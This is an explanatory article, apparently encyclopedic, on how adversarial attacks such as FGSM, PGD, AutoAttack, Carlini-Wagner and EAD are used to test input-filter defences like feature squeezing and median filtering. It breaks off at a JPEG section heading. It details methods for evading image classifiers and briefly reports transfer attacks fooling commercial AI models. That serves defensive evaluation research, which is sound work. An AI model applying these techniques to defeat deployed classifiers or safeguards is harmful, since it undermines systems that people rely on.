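# Attacks used to test input filters that protect neural network classifiers

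## Input filters, test attacks and how strength is measured

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, gives each possible class a score, and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers have known since 2013 that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels can make a neural network classifier mislabel an image it otherwise gets right, often without a person noticing any difference. An input filter is one proposed defense. It alters the image before the classifier receives it, for example by blurring, compressing or redrawing it, to try to remove the attacker's changes.

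A tester checks whether a filter works by perturbing test images as an attacker would, running them through the filter and classifier, and counting how many are still classified correctly. The count depends on the quality of the attack as well as the filter, so a poor attack can make a useless filter look excellent.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Write an image as a list $x$ of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let $y$ be its correct class. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, define an adversarial example as a second image $x'$ that lies close to $x$ and gets a wrong answer from the classifier $f$:

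$$\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y.$$

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, picked beforehand, which is harder.

The attacker's budget, ε, limits the size of the change to an input, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, a common L∞ budget is 8/255, about 0.031, so each value may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. A common L2 budget is 0.5. The two limits allow different changes. Moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a change of Euclidean length 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget, while the L2 budget allows a change of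 0.5 to a single value, which the L∞ budget forbids. Papers also report L2 budgets on different scales. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises by the number of pixels and so reports budgets such as 0.005.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that the norm-bounded setting is highly limited and a poor match for real threats. It defends the setting because a norm makes a robustness claim precise enough to refute, and because a system that fails under small, norm-bounded perturbations will almost certainly fail under less constrained ones too.

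### Why filters appeal

The defended system computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the filter and $f$ is the classifier. In the pattern that Athalye and colleagues describe, $f$ is pretrained and $g$ is a preprocessor, such as a denoiser, with $g(x) \approx x$.

A median filter or a JPEG encoder is attractive as a defence because it takes very little computation and leaves the network's weights unchanged. The main rival, adversarial training, trains the network on attacked images from the start. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images attacked with seven gradient steps. Its accuracy on clean photographs was 87.3%, against 95.2% after ordinary training.

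The other attraction of input filters is that adversarial perturbations look like noise, which engineers have been removing from images for decades. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, plotted the most damaging L∞ perturbation for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, and a human viewer would not readily connect the pattern with either digit. However, such a perturbation affects the classifier differently from random noise. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image by the weighted sum $w^\top x$. Random noise with mean zero shifts that sum by zero on average, because positive and negative changes cancel. An adversarial perturbation changes each pixel by ε with the sign of the matching weight in $w$, so all the changes shift the sum in the same direction, by a total of ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For $n$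 pixels and an average absolute weight of $m$, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the size of the image even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A filter has to remove this alignment with the classifier's weights, and it can remove much of the visible speckle while leaving the alignment intact.

### FGSM and PGD

Most test attacks follow the gradient. Let $L(f(x), y)$ be a loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly on $x$. Close to $x$ the loss behaves roughly like a linear function, $L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x L$, and under an L∞ limit the best choice of $\delta$ moves every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

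$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big).$$

For a linear two-class model, the FGSM formula is exact, so no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. At ε = 0.25 it raised the error of the 3-versus-7 classifier from 1.6% to 99%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributed the vulnerability of deep networks to near-linear behaviour, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines through the input space and found significantly more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The gradient at the clean image may therefore predict the loss at a distance of ε poorly.

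Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and looking again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves the image back inside the budget if a step takes it outside. Under L∞, the projection clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range from 0 to 1. Under L2, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks the total change if its length exceeds ε. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget, and the tester can run it again from other points.

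Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in a number of ways at the same L∞ budget, 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Some of their figures:

| Attack | Computed on | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
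| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |

Network and budget are the same in every row, and yet the "robust accuracy" runs from 46% to 86%.

### Why every result is an upper estimate

Testers want to know $R(\varepsilon)$, the share of test images that have no adversarial example within the budget $\varepsilon$. An attack cannot compute it because the region around each image contains far too many points to check. A successful attack proves that the image has an adversarial example. If the attack fails, the image may be safe, or the attack may have missed an example that a better one would find. Measured accuracy can therefore exceed $R(\varepsilon)$ by any amount, but it cannot fall below $R(\varepsilon)$ if the attack stays within the budget.

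Ordinary test statistics don't measure strength against attack. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate average accuracy, but an attacker looks for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of showing the failure. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) argue that a given attack defines a tractable substitute for the true worst-case objective, and that a defence can end up doing well on the substitute alone. To support this, they attacked several published defences with gradient-free methods and reduced their accuracy to near zero.

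Sometimes an overstated accuracy can be spotted without running an attack. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 0.7. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey. The classifier can give that grey image only one label, so 70% accuracy on a task with many classes must be an artefact of the test.

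Attacks measure an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and occasionally a mathematical proof provides a lower bound as well. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) measured 93.96% robust accuracy on one model for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. That model has a verified lower bound of 93.32%, so the true figure lies between the two. Without such a proof, a tester has only the upper bound and can make it informative only by using stronger attacks.

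### What makes an attack strong

An attack's strength depends on seven settings: the budget, the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts, the loss, the margin by which the wrong class must outscore the correct one, and (for filters with a random element) the number of random samples used to estimate each gradient.

The budget is part of the security claim, while the other six settings describe how hard the tester tried. Carlini and colleagues insist that if a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack has to succeed within 1.5 to refute the claim. Success under some other limit may be worth knowing, but it falls outside the claim. A defence's claim can't reasonably be limited to attackers who stop after 20 steps, so the tester should keep the budget fixed and increase the effort until accuracy stops falling. Carlini and colleagues' rule of thumb is that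 doubling the number of steps should no longer increase the attack's success. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, depending on how many the attack needed to converge.

The number of attack steps is the easiest setting to get wrong. Adversarial logit pairing is a training method that pushes a network to give similar scores to a clean image and its attacked version. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) used the method's own evaluation code and found that accuracy dropped significantly when PGD ran for 100 steps instead of the default 20. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.1% at an L∞ budget of 16/255. The training had made the attack slower to converge without making the network any safer. These results were on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On smaller datasets, *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit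 Regularization Methods* (2019) found that the method's gains held up even under 1,000 steps.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports accuracy that levels off as the attack runs longer. A CIFAR-10 network trained to keep its scores small had 49.73% accuracy after 20 steps, 42.36% after 100, 41.58% after 400 and 40.94% after 1,000. Stopping at 20 steps would have overstated accuracy by almost nine points compared with 1,000 steps, while going from 400 to 1,000 lowered it by less than one point. Part of the reason is that images fail at different times. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which each image first failed during a 20-step attack. For an ordinarily trained model, almost all failures came at the first update. For a model with intermediate robustness, some images failed only after many steps, and a shorter attack would have counted these as robust.

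A flat curve can still be misleading, since the attack may have stopped improving because it is stuck. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined logit pairing and a form of logit squeezing and concluded that some of these methods make the loss surface rougher, which hinders gradient attacks without eliminating adversarial examples. It recommends searching over the PGD settings and restarting many times from random points. Even on the well-behaved MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, more restarts and steps lowered the measured accuracy. One 40-step run left 93.2% accuracy, twenty such runs left 90.4%, and twenty runs of 100 steps left 89.3%.

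An attack's strength also depends on its step size. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum at seven fixed step sizes and found that the loss tended to plateau short of the best value at every size. They conclude that the number of iterations alone is a misleading measure of strength.

The loss can sink an attack however long it runs. What the tester wants is an error, but errors are all-or-nothing and have no useful gradient, so the attack climbs a smooth substitute, usually the cross-entropy loss. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives a small three-class network in which the point that maximises the substitute is one the network still classifies correctly. A cruder failure is numerical. Write $z_i$ for the network's raw scores and $p_i$ for the probabilities it derives from them. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

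$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i,$$

and when the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, the other $p_i$ are close to 0, and every term vanishes. The computer rounds the result to zero and the attack stands still. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein got it down only to 79.67% with cross-entropy; a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores took it to 41.16%.

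The confidence margin and the number of random draws matter especially when testing filters. An attack that stops as soon as the image is misclassified leaves it close to the decision boundary, where slight smoothing can restore the correct class. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest successful perturbation, so it has a confidence parameter κ that sets a wider margin for the wrong class. If the filter uses random numbers, a gradient computed from one draw may point the wrong way for the next, so testers average over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

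### AutoAttack

Few testers will tune six settings by hand for every defence, and those who built the defence have little incentive to do so. Croce and Hein addressed this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with preset settings.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that manage their own step size. They begin with steps of 2ε, and at set checkpoints they halve the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving; after each halving they resume from the best point so far. One version climbs the cross-entropy. The other aims at nine wrong classes in turn and uses a targeted form of the authors' difference of logits ratio, whose basic version is

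$$\frac{z_{\text{wrong}} - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is the best score among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall, so the ratio is positive exactly when the classifier errs. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, which removes the vanishing gradient described above. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

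On 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the papers reported for all but one, where the difference was 0.03 points. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. By 2022 the suite had become the common test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes as covering more than 120 defence models. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. For randomised defences, they changed the fixed settings to average 20 gradients per step. They also dropped FAB from most of these runs because its results lie so near the decision boundary that a small variation undoes them.

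### What the attacker knows, and what the attack takes into account

In a white-box test, the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the filter except any random numbers the filter will draw. In a grey-box test, the attacker knows the classifier but not the filter. A black-box attacker knows neither, and can at most send queries to the system or build a substitute for it. Transfer attacks are computed on a substitute and then tried on the real target. They work because separately trained networks tend to make similar mistakes.

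The last two rows of the CIFAR-10 table are transfer attacks, which are much weaker than the direct ones, especially when the substitute model had not gone through the same training. Attackers can improve transfer attacks, and even the basic version remains a practical concern. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used plain PGD on publicly available image models to fool commercial systems including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. However, a failed transfer attack is little evidence of how a filter would perform in the worst case.

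Whether an attack takes the filter into account is separate from how much the attacker knows. An oblivious attack computes its perturbation on $f$ and ignores $g$, while an adaptive attack targets $f(g(x))$. An attacker with full white-box knowledge can still run an oblivious attack by taking the gradient of the bare classifier. An attacker without access to the system's internals can run an adaptive attack by querying the whole system or by putting a likely filter in front of a substitute classifier.

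Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Surviving such attackers is a bare minimum and does not suggest that a defence will hold. This view follows Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography: assume that the enemy knows the method, and keep secret only what is easy to replace, such as a key. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defences whose designers tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

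The first step in adapting an attack to a filter is simply to include the preprocessing in the attack. If $g$ is smooth, taking gradients through the combined system is often enough. If it has no usable gradient, the attacker can run the real filter in the forward pass and substitute a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a method called BPDA. But an adaptive test can still be bad. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen recent defences they picked, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation, and they conclude that nobody can automate the design of such attacks. That applies to AutoAttack as well, which will attack the wrong function if the tester gives it $f$ instead of $f(g(\cdot))$.

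### A filter on four pixels

A small example shows how much the results of oblivious and adaptive tests can differ. An image has four pixels, all equal to 0.5, and a linear classifier has weights $(3, -2, 3, -2)$ and a constant term of $-0.9$. The clean score is $1.5 - 1 + 1.5 - 1 - 0.9 = +0.1$. The classification is correct if the score is positive and wrong if it is negative. The filter replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average and does the same for pixels 3 and 4, so it leaves the clean image unchanged.

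The first attack targets the classifier without the filter. A sign step lowers the score by moving each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which changes the input by $(-\varepsilon, +\varepsilon, -\varepsilon, +\varepsilon)$. The score falls by $(3+2+3+2)\varepsilon = 10\varepsilon$, and the classifier starts making errors once ε exceeds 0.01.

In the same perturbed image, pixel 1 is lower by ε and pixel 2 is higher by ε, so their average is unchanged, and the same holds for pixels 3 and 4. The filter therefore passes the clean image to the classifier at every ε, so the filter appears perfectly robust in an oblivious test.

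The adaptive attack targets the whole system, including the filter. Pixels 1 and 2 affect the score only through their average, which has weight $3 - 2 = 1$, so each pixel has an effective weight of 0.5. The same is true of pixels 3 and 4. The attack's sign step, computed through the filter, therefore darkens all four pixels by ε. Averaging doesn't alter a uniform change, so the score falls by $4 \times 0.5\,\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$, and errors start above ε = 0.05.

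The filter helps, because the attacker now needs five times the budget. The oblivious test finds that the filter holds at both ε = 0.03 and ε = 0.06, but this is correct only at 0.03, and only by coincidence. Using more steps or starting points would not have exposed the mistake at 0.06. The bare classifier's gradient is the same everywhere, so even a thousand steps of PGD from each of a hundred starting points would end at the same perturbation, which the filter cancels.

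The cancellation is this complete only because a sign step moves every pixel by the same amount. An oblivious L2 attack moves each pixel in proportion to its weight, by $-3$ parts and $+2$ parts, so the average shifts slightly. That attack would cause errors once its L2 budget passed about 0.51, while an L2 attack computed through the filter needs a budget of 0.1.

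## Feature squeezing and the choice of attack strength

Feature squeezing is a defence built from filters almost as simple as the pixel averaging above. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) based the defence on the observation that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their first test results looked excellent. Within about a year, two other groups had evaded the defence, and debate turned to whether their attacks had changed the images too much to count as valid.

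### How the detector works

Xu and colleagues use three filters. Bit-depth reduction rounds every colour value to a coarser scale. To keep $i$ bits, it multiplies a value between 0 and 1 by $2^i-1$, rounds to the nearest whole number and divides by the same number. One bit leaves only black and white, and four bits leave 16 levels. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a window around it, usually 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 pixels, which removes isolated specks and keeps edges sharp. The third filter, non-local means, finds similar patches across a wider area and averages them.

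They advise against using any one of these filters as a defence by itself. Against a one-bit filter, an attacker could submit a picture in which every pixel is either 0.49 or 0.51. A person would see flat grey, but the filter would turn the picture into whatever black-and-white image the attacker chose.

Their defence instead runs the classifier on the image as it arrived and again on a filtered copy, and checks whether the answers agree. Let $p(x)$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the classes. The score is

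$$s(x) = \|p(x) - p(g(x))\|_1,$$

the sum of the absolute differences, which runs from 0 for identical answers to 2 for complete certainty about two different classes. With several filters, the detector takes the largest score. It rejects the input if the score passes a threshold, which Xu and colleagues set so that no more than 5% of clean training images exceed it.

That threshold was 0.0029 on MNIST and 1.1402 on CIFAR-10. MNIST digits are already nearly black and white, and the filters hardly change them. Suppose the classifier is certain of a wrong class on the unfiltered image and gives that class probability $q$ on the filtered copy. The score is then $2(1-q)$, so an attack evades the MNIST detector only if $q$ stays above 0.9985, while on CIFAR-10 it only has to stay above 0.43.

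### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its margin

PGD fixes a budget and looks for the highest loss inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned this round: their attack fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest change that brings it about. For a target class $t$, the L2 version solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big), \qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^d,$$

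where $z_i$ are the network's raw scores. The first term is the size of the change. The second is the amount by which the target class trails its strongest rival, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant $c$ balances the two, and the attack searches for the smallest $c$ that still produces a success. An untargeted version replaces the inner difference with the lead of the correct class over the best of the others.

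Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their own attacks. With this setting, the second term becomes constant once the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. Only the size term then has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The search therefore ends at the decision boundary, where the two classes have almost equal scores.

A filter has to do very little to undo such a change. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's raw score varies almost linearly along the straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one, so a linear sketch is reasonable. Let the correct class lead by $M$ on the clean image and the target class lead by κ on the attacked one. The perturbation has shifted the margin by $M+\kappa$. If the filter cancels a share $r$ of that shift, the target still wins only if

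$$(1-r)(M+\kappa) > M, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \kappa > \frac{rM}{1-r}.$$

At κ = 0 the attack fails for any $r$ above zero. With $M = 20$ and $r = 0.2$, κ has to exceed 5, which makes the perturbation 25% longer than the shortest one that fools the unfiltered classifier. So filtering most easily undoes the shortest perturbation, and a modestly longer one may still fool the classifier after filtering.

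Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attacks at their default strength and passed the resulting images through a 2-by-2 median filter. The filter cut the success rate of targeted attacks from nearly 100% to under 6%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under the untargeted attacks from zero to between 66% and 71%, close to the filtered classifier's 73.0% accuracy on clean images. Xu and colleagues attribute the filter's effectiveness partly to how little the attacks change the images.

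Choosing κ is difficult because it is measured in units of raw score, and the scale of raw scores varies between networks. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, defensive distillation, the training method they set out to break, raised the average total size of the raw scores from 5.8 to 482. A margin of 10 is large for the undistilled network but negligible for the distilled one, so a tester has to try a range of values. Carlini and Wagner had already recommended using high-confidence examples to check whether attacks transfer from an undefended network to a defended one, and an oblivious attack on a filter is such a transfer.

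Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended the attack by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot h(x+\delta) + \beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

Here $h$ is the same margin term as before, including κ, and setting β = 0 gives the Carlini-Wagner attack. After each gradient step, the algorithm resets any pixel value that has moved by β or less from the original and moves every other value back toward its original by β. The resulting perturbation changes fewer pixels by larger amounts. Chen and colleagues found that such examples transfer well. On MNIST, examples made on an undefended network fooled a defensively distilled one nearly 99% of the time.

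### Eleven attacks that ignored the filters

In the main test of their detector, Xu and colleagues assumed the attacker knew everything about the classifier but nothing about the filters. They ran eleven attacks on 100 correctly classified images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Eight attacks were targeted, including all six Carlini-Wagner variants. The best combination of filters detected 98.2% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, while rejecting 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of clean images.

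The averages hide a wide spread. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, with I-FGSM standing for FGSM repeated in small steps and DeepFool for an attack that moves towards the nearest decision boundary and stops once it is across:

| Attack | Mean L∞ | Mean L2 | Successful examples detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | 0.016 | 0.863 | 20.8% |
| I-FGSM, untargeted | 0.008 | 0.368 | 55.0% |
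| DeepFool, untargeted | 0.028 | 0.235 | 77.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, next class | 0.034 | 0.288 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2, least likely class | 0.042 | 0.358 | 100% |

FGSM, the oldest and crudest attack, did best against the detector. Xu and colleagues called this surprising and suspected that FGSM evades detection because it makes larger changes than the more refined attacks. But size can't be the whole explanation, because I-FGSM and the least-likely-class attack made changes of almost the same L2 length, and the detector caught 55% of the I-FGSM examples and all of the least-likely-class ones. The linear sketch suggests a better explanation. The least-likely class is far away, so a change of length 0.36 only just reaches it, while an untargeted change of the same length goes well past the nearest boundary.

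The DeepFool result shows that the detector can also miss low-confidence adversarial examples. Just over a decision boundary, the correct class and the wrong one each have a probability near 0.5. If the filter then restores the correct class with full certainty, the score is only about 1, which is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14, so the detector accepts the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks to produce high-confidence examples, arguing that a system would easily reject the others, but the detector they tested has no separate check on confidence.

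An attacker can choose the attack, so the lowest detection rate matters more than the average. FGSM, using a single gradient step that ignored the filters and half the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, fooled the CIFAR-10 classifier on 85% of the images. The detector missed about 79% of those successes, so the system was wrong and raised no alarm on roughly two thirds of the images. The average detection rate of 84.5% comes mostly from targeted attacks designed to stop as early as possible.

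*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) states that the original tests used κ = 10, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.008 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 value matches the original setting for I-FGSM, but FGSM used 0.016. The κ value is also doubtful for CIFAR-10. With κ = 10, the target class's raw score must lead every other by at least 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as its nearest rival and puts confidence at 99.96% or higher with ten classes. Xu and colleagues report a mean confidence of 97.9% for the next-class attack, so either the margin was smaller or rounding the finished images to 8-bit values reduced it.

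### Attacking each filter, then the detector

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested the filters against an attacker who knows about them. It used a Carlini-Wagner-style search on about 100 images per dataset and recorded how much L2 change each filter forced the attacker to make.

The median filter did not force the attack to make larger changes. Warren He and colleagues wrote a version of the filter that gradients can pass through and attacked the combined system. With a 2-by-2 window on CIFAR-10, they found an adversarial example for every image at a mean L2 distance of 0.205, against 0.214 with no filter. On MNIST, a 3-by-3 window gave 1.29, against 1.38 with no filter, and a 5-by-5 window made the attack much easier, reducing the distance to 0.612. The reason is similar to that in the four-pixel example. A median filter removes a pixel that differs from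 its neighbours, but if the attack shifts neighbouring pixels together, the median shifts too.

Bit-depth reduction was harder to defeat. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so He and colleagues ran the search on the network without the rounding step and checked after each update whether the rounded image fooled the classifier. They repeated this from several random starting points and kept the successful image closest to the original. The attack succeeded on every image, but the mean distance rose to 0.945 on CIFAR-10 with 3-bit colour and to 3.86 on MNIST with one-bit rounding.

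To evade the combined detector, an attack must make the classifier mislabel the original image and produce similar outputs on the filtered copies. He et al. computed gradients through only the unfiltered and median-filtered branches, but included the rounding branch when computing the score. They again succeeded on every image. The mean L2 distance was 4.76 on MNIST and 0.601 on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples had a lower average score (0.168) than clean images (0.225), so lowering the threshold would have rejected clean images first.

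The CIFAR-10 figure is odd because evading both filters took less change than evading 3-bit colour alone. An image for which all three outputs closely agree on a wrong class usually evades the colour filter too, so evading both should take at least as much change. The search against 3-bit colour probably missed the smallest perturbation, in which case 0.945 overstates the protection the filter gives. An attack can only give upper estimates of the smallest perturbation and of robust accuracy.

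### Raising the margin

Sharma and Chen went back to attacks that ignore the filters and made them stronger. They attacked the same networks that Xu and colleagues had used, with the same detector settings and thresholds, and raised κ step by step. These are their untargeted results on CIFAR-10:

| κ | Carlini-Wagner: evaded | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ | EAD: evaded | Mean L2 | Mean L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
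| 10 | 32% | 0.274 | 0.033 | 46% | 0.379 | 0.079 |
| 30 | 78% | 0.712 | 0.073 | 78% | 0.876 | 0.146 |
| 50 | 96% | 1.416 | 0.130 | 94% | 1.550 | 0.206 |
| 70 | 100% | 2.827 | 0.243 | 100% | 2.670 | 0.317 |

At κ = 10, the targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks never evaded the detector, which agrees with the original tests. The untargeted attack at the same κ evaded it in 32% of cases with a smaller perturbation. The original evaluation of the joint detector included no untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack, so part of the detector's apparent strength came from giving the attacker a harder task. Targeted attacks evaded the detector more often as κ rose. When the target was the next class, 51% evaded it at κ = 30 and 98% at κ = 50.

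In Sharma and Chen's table, EAD beats the Carlini-Wagner attack at low κ, ties with it at κ = 30 and falls slightly behind at κ = 50, although they write that EAD wins in all cases. EAD is better on MNIST, where at κ = 20 it evaded the detector in 80% of untargeted cases, compared with 15% for the Carlini-Wagner attack. With a large enough budget, I-FGSM evaded both detectors in every untargeted attack, at a mean L∞ change of 0.070 on CIFAR-10 and 0.900 on MNIST. Sharma and Chen concede that the resulting MNIST images are clearly distorted.

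### How much change is fair?

In the published version of their paper, Xu and colleagues responded that He and colleagues had tested the attack against an earlier detector. Its threshold on MNIST was 0.3076, about a hundred times looser than the final detector's 0.0029. Xu and colleagues reran the attack against the final detector, taking roughly 20 seconds per image, and the untargeted success rate fell from 100% to 68%. Targeted attacks succeeded 44% of the time when the target was the next class and 24% when it was the least likely class.

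Xu and colleagues also pointed out that the attack put no limit on how much a pixel's value could change, which lets an attacker turn any image into any other. The successful examples had average L∞ changes between 0.79 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white. Xu and colleagues then clipped the perturbations to various limits. At ε = 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded in 1% of cases and the targeted attacks in none.

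Drawing the cutoff between black and white at random around 0.5, to make the filter unpredictable, reduced the success rate of untargeted attacks from 68% to 17% when the size of the distortion was unlimited. When the attacker prepared for three cutoffs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6), the rate rose to 46.5%, but this required even larger distortions.

The objection about the size of the changes is sound in principle, and it also applies to Sharma and Chen's MNIST results, where even the weakest setting has a mean L∞ change of 0.568. The one-bit filter can also be expected to help when each pixel can change by at most 0.3, because it rounds at 0.5 and a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8 cannot cross that cutoff. Most pixels in a scanned digit are close to black or white, so the attacker can flip only the grey ones, mainly along the edges of the strokes. This protection does not carry over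 to CIFAR-10, because the colour values of photographs are spread over the whole range and many lie close to a rounding point.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Xu and colleagues describe clipping the perturbations, which suggests that they trimmed finished examples instead of searching within the limit from the start. The attack minimises L2 distance and can rely on a few very large pixel changes. Cutting a change of 0.8 to 0.3 removes most of its effect, and nothing in the procedure lets other pixels make up for the loss. PGD projects back within the limit after every step so that later steps can compensate. An attack that targeted the detector and searched within ε = 0.3 throughout would do at least as well as the trimmed one if it searched well, and might do much better.

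Xu and colleagues also applied the limit unevenly. In their MNIST tests, the Carlini-Wagner L2 examples had mean L∞ changes of 0.66 and 0.73, and the attacks that alter only a few pixels had changes close to 1. They credited the detector with catching at least 91% of the examples from each of these attacks. The untargeted adaptive examples that evaded the detector had a mean L2 change of 2.80, slightly less than the 2.87 of the next-class Carlini-Wagner examples in the original test. It is hard to see why the Carlini-Wagner examples should count as legitimate adversarial examples and the adaptive ones should not.

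Sharma and Chen instead propose raising the strength of the attack for as long as the image still looks like the original to a person. This limit is closer to what a real attacker cares about, but nobody can check it by calculation, and two people may disagree about the same image.

Testers can choose κ and the perturbation budget separately, but raising κ in a Carlini-Wagner attack also tends to increase the size of the change. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 in L2. At κ = 10, the evasion rate was 32% and the mean change was 0.274, so most of the evasions probably count against a claim made at that limit. At κ = 50, the success rate was 96%, but the mean change was 1.416, nearly three times the limit, so this result is weak evidence against such a claim. A tester can separate the effect of κ from that of a larger budget by running the attack at many values of κ and counting, for each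 image, only the successes within the budget. Readers can't work out that count from Sharma and Chen's averages.

An attacker who knows about the filter also seems to need much less distortion. He et al. reached 100% success on CIFAR-10 at a mean L2 distance of 0.601, less than half of what the oblivious attack needed for 96%. The comparison is rough because they attacked an earlier detector with 3-bit colour and no non-local means, but it suggests that a stronger test did not require much larger distortion.

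The dispute hardly matters for CIFAR-10, because the original paper's own results already showed plain FGSM beating the detector at a reasonable perturbation budget. The MNIST claim is still open. Confirming or overturning the 1% figure would require an adaptive attack on the final detector, with the threshold at 0.0029 and every step kept within 0.3, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one.

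## JPEG compression and attacks through a filter without gradients

Rounding colour values resisted attacks better than median filtering because rounding gives an attacker no gradient to follow. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, also depends on rounding but damages the picture far less visibly. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers tested compressing every image with JPEG before classifying it, and some reported large gains in accuracy under attack. The attacks in those tests ignored the compression. An attacker can account for it by writing a version of JPEG that has a gradient, or by running the real JPEG and using the gradient of a similar function.

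### What JPEG does to an image

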